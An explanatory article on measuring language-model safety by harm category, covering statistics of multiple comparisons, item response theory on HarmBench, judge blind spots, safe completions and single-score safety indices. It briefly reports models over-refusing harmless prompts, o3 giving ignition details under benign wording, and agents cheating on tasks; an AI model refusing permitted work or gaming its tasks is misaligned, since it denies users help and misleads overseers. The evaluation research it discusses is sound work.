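Comparing many categories also produces false alarms. Suppose two models are equally safe and a researcher tests for a difference in each of 14 categories, using the usual 5% threshold. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With 44 categories it is about 90%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.4% for 14 categories. This prevents most false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect, so researchers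 need more prompts.

### Does a benchmark measure one trait?

An average would be less of a problem if all the prompts measured the same thing, such as a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether they do, using results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues chose the leaderboard's five benchmarks to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception (*HELM Safety*).

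Four of the leaderboard's five benchmarks could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of these, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so they hardly distinguish one model from another. If the leaderboard weights all five equally, a ten-point fall on the fourth, HarmBench, would lower the overall score by only two points.

Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. Two AI judges had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer passed only if both gave it full marks. The average pass rate was 67%, which left enough variation to study.

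The analysis used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of passing. If a is 2 and θ exceeds b by 1, the chance is 88%.

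This version assumes one trait explains all the results. Other versions give each model several values of θ, one for each trait. The team fitted each version to 80% of the results and used it to predict the other 20%. The table shows each version's prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) and the typical probability it gave to the actual results.

| Assumed structure | Prediction error | Typical probability of the actual result |
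|---|---|---|
| One trait, basic form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, best form | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unnamed traits | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three types of response | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven content categories | 0.255 | 77% |

One trait is clearly too few. The three-type structure separates responses to direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The other structure uses seven content categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. The two structures predict about equally well, and Stewart and colleagues prefer the three types because they need fewer fitted parameters. On this benchmark, knowing a request's subject improves prediction hardly any more than knowing the kind of task it sets.

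Copyright accounts for much of the structure. In the seven-category version, it correlates with the other categories at 0.34 to 0.64, while most of the others correlate with one another at about 0.65 to 0.85. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with recognising harm. But after they removed copyright, separating direct requests from those in longer scenarios still reduced prediction error slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278.

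The correlations suggest that category scores contain some of the same information. A model that handles harassment well probably handles misinformation fairly well too. But a correlation of 0.75 means that one score accounts for only about 56% of the variation in the other, so a model can do well in one category and still be weak in another.

A single score can also distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall ability and looked for prompts on which the two groups still differed. To avoid false alarms, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no real differences and set the threshold by the largest difference in each. Thirteen prompts passed this threshold when models were matched on overall ability, but only one did when they were matched separately on each type of response. When they were matched on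 the seven content categories, two prompts passed, both about cybercrime.

The averaging may therefore have created most of the apparent differences. However, matching models on their cybercrime scores would also hide any real gap between the companies on cybercrime, so the drop from 13 to one does not show that the companies are alike. Counting models also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because models from the same company often share training data and methods.

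The results apply only to the way HELM runs HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each request directly, while the original benchmark wraps requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different judge. Two scores labelled "HarmBench" may therefore not measure the same behaviour.

### Harms that the judge cannot see

More prompts make a score more precise, but they don't correct a judge that consistently misses one kind of harm. If s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

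measured harm rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of prompts about violence and 30% of prompts about financial advice. If a judge detects 90% of the harmful answers about violence but only 10% of those about finance, and never flags a harmless answer, it will report rates of 27% and 3%. A reader would wrongly conclude from those scores that the model is much safer on finance.

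Something like this may have happened in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, a 2026 study by Xue, Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied refusal triggers). The researchers gave harmful prompts to four image generators and checked the images with two automatic detectors, one for nudity and one for unsafe images in general. For FLUX.1 Dev, the detectors flagged 33% of images from hate speech prompts and 28% from physical harm prompts, but only about 3% from prompts about legal opinions or economic harm.

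Xue and colleagues warn against reading the low figures as evidence of safety, because the detectors may have had too few training examples of rare categories to recognise them. Xue and colleagues did not test this explanation by having people check the images. The images may instead have been harmless, since it is unclear what would make a picture of a legal opinion dangerous. The detectors also flagged 59% of the images that another model, Qwen-Image, made from malware prompts. A picture is not working malware, so the detectors were probably responding to something else in those images. A high category score can therefore be as hard to interpret as a low one.

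Judges of text also misclassify some kinds of answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these incoherent answers unsafe, which raised the model's measured harm rate from 27% to 49%.

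Their other results show that a conclusion about safety can depend on the test. After training on school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on *SORRY-Bench* but less safe on a set of prompts from BeaverTails.

A developer can check a judge for blind spots by having people label a sample of answers in every category. One overall agreement figure is not enough. Li and colleagues checked their judge on 100 responses, only about seven for each of their 14 categories, so it could be wrong about most of one category without lowering the overall figure by much.

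### When refusal is not the aim

Refusal rates count refusal as the right response to every harmful prompt. That is reasonable for a request to write a death threat, but it works badly when a model can safely give part of what the user wants. OpenAI's August 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* uses a question about fireworks to illustrate the problem.

Researchers asked OpenAI's o3, an older model trained to refuse, for the electrical current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. It gave full technical details, but refused outright when they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. The information would have been equally useful to someone building a bomb either way, so o3 was judging the user's apparent intent rather than what its answer would make possible.

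GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions, declined to provide the figures but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. A search for refusal phrases would not show whether this answer was safe or useful. It would count the answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology, and would probably count the same help without the apology as compliance.

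OpenAI therefore measured three things separately:

- **Safety.** Does the answer break the policy for its category?
- **Helpfulness.** If the answer is safe, how useful is it, on a scale from 1 to 4? A flat refusal gets 1.
- **Severity.** If the answer is unsafe, how much harm could it do, from negligible to high?

The training reward uses the first two, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy earns 0 × 1 = 0. A flat refusal might earn 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous details might earn 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. A model can therefore earn a higher reward while refusing less often.

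Human reviewers compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model more helpful in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so these results don't depend on its definition of safety.

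Models can differ in how serious their failures are, which a failure rate doesn't measure. On prompts related to biological weapons, 43% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high risk, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. The overall finding also doesn't hold equally in every category. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests, although the researchers think the extra failures were mostly less serious.

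Deciding whether a model refused is fairly easy, but deciding whether a partial answer about a virus would help an attacker may take a specialist. For harms where any help is unacceptable, a refusal rate may still be the better measure because it leaves less room for error.

### The argument for a single number

Most people who choose a model will not read 44 scores with intervals. On 1 December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that reduces five evaluations to one score. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the firm explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, so a model that refuses everything can't get the top score. The index gives more weight to refusals.

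The index deals with some of the problems of averaging by starting with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as child safety and weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. Averaging makes more sense when refusal is clearly correct in every category. A single public number may also put more pressure on developers than a long table that few people read.

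The main objection is that strong categories can still offset a weak one in the average. The weighting can also give very different models the same score. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones would score 86%, the same as a model that manages 86% on both. A hospital and a children's app would probably prefer different models.

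The index's narrow scope also leaves out some of the areas where models seem weakest, including privacy, so someone who reads it as a measure of general safety could be badly misled. A score based on refusals is an awkward fit for self-harm, one of the risks in the accompanying taxonomy, because a person in crisis needs a supportive reply.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models without safety filters. This is a sensible way to find out what a determined user could obtain, but a commercial model's score may reflect its filters more than its safety training, as with Anthropic's models in biology.

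The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, averages six tests into a Risk Index from 0 to 100 (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). Gray Swan, a security company, instead publishes each result separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its report on Gemini 4 Neon lists 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for cheating on tasks. Combining the last figure with the first two would be hard to justify, because a chatbot that helps with a weapon poses very different risks from an agent that cheats on a programming task.

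A single overall score is most useful for ruling out models that do badly on harms everyone agrees about. A buyer with a particular use in mind still needs the scores for the categories relevant to that use.

### What a useful category report contains

A category report should give the number of prompts and failures, not just a percentage, so that readers can calculate an uncertainty interval themselves. It should test stated and implied versions of the same harms, because Karne's results show that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. It should also include harmless prompts on the same subjects, because a model's refusal rate on dangerous prompts doesn't show how often it refuses harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues, whose results page gives an interval for each rate, found that nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts, but their refusal rates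 on harmless ones ranged from 3% to 91%.

The table shows what such a report might look like for fraud, with invented figures.

| Fraud prompts | Prompts | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stated, unsafe answer | 300 | 6 | 2% | 0.9–4.3% |
| Harm implied, unsafe answer | 300 | 96 | 32% | 27–37% |
| Harmless counterpart, refused | 300 | 24 | 8% | 5–12% |

The overall failure rate for the 600 harmful prompts would be 17%, which describes neither kind of request well. A developer who saw only that figure might add more examples of openly stated fraud, which the model already handles.

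The report should also state how severe the failures were, how often the judge agreed with human raters in that category, and whether any filters were running. With 300 prompts in each row, 14 categories would take 12,600 prompts. A developer who can't run that many could use large samples for the harms where a failure would be worst and smaller ones elsewhere, as long as the intervals show which scores are less precise.
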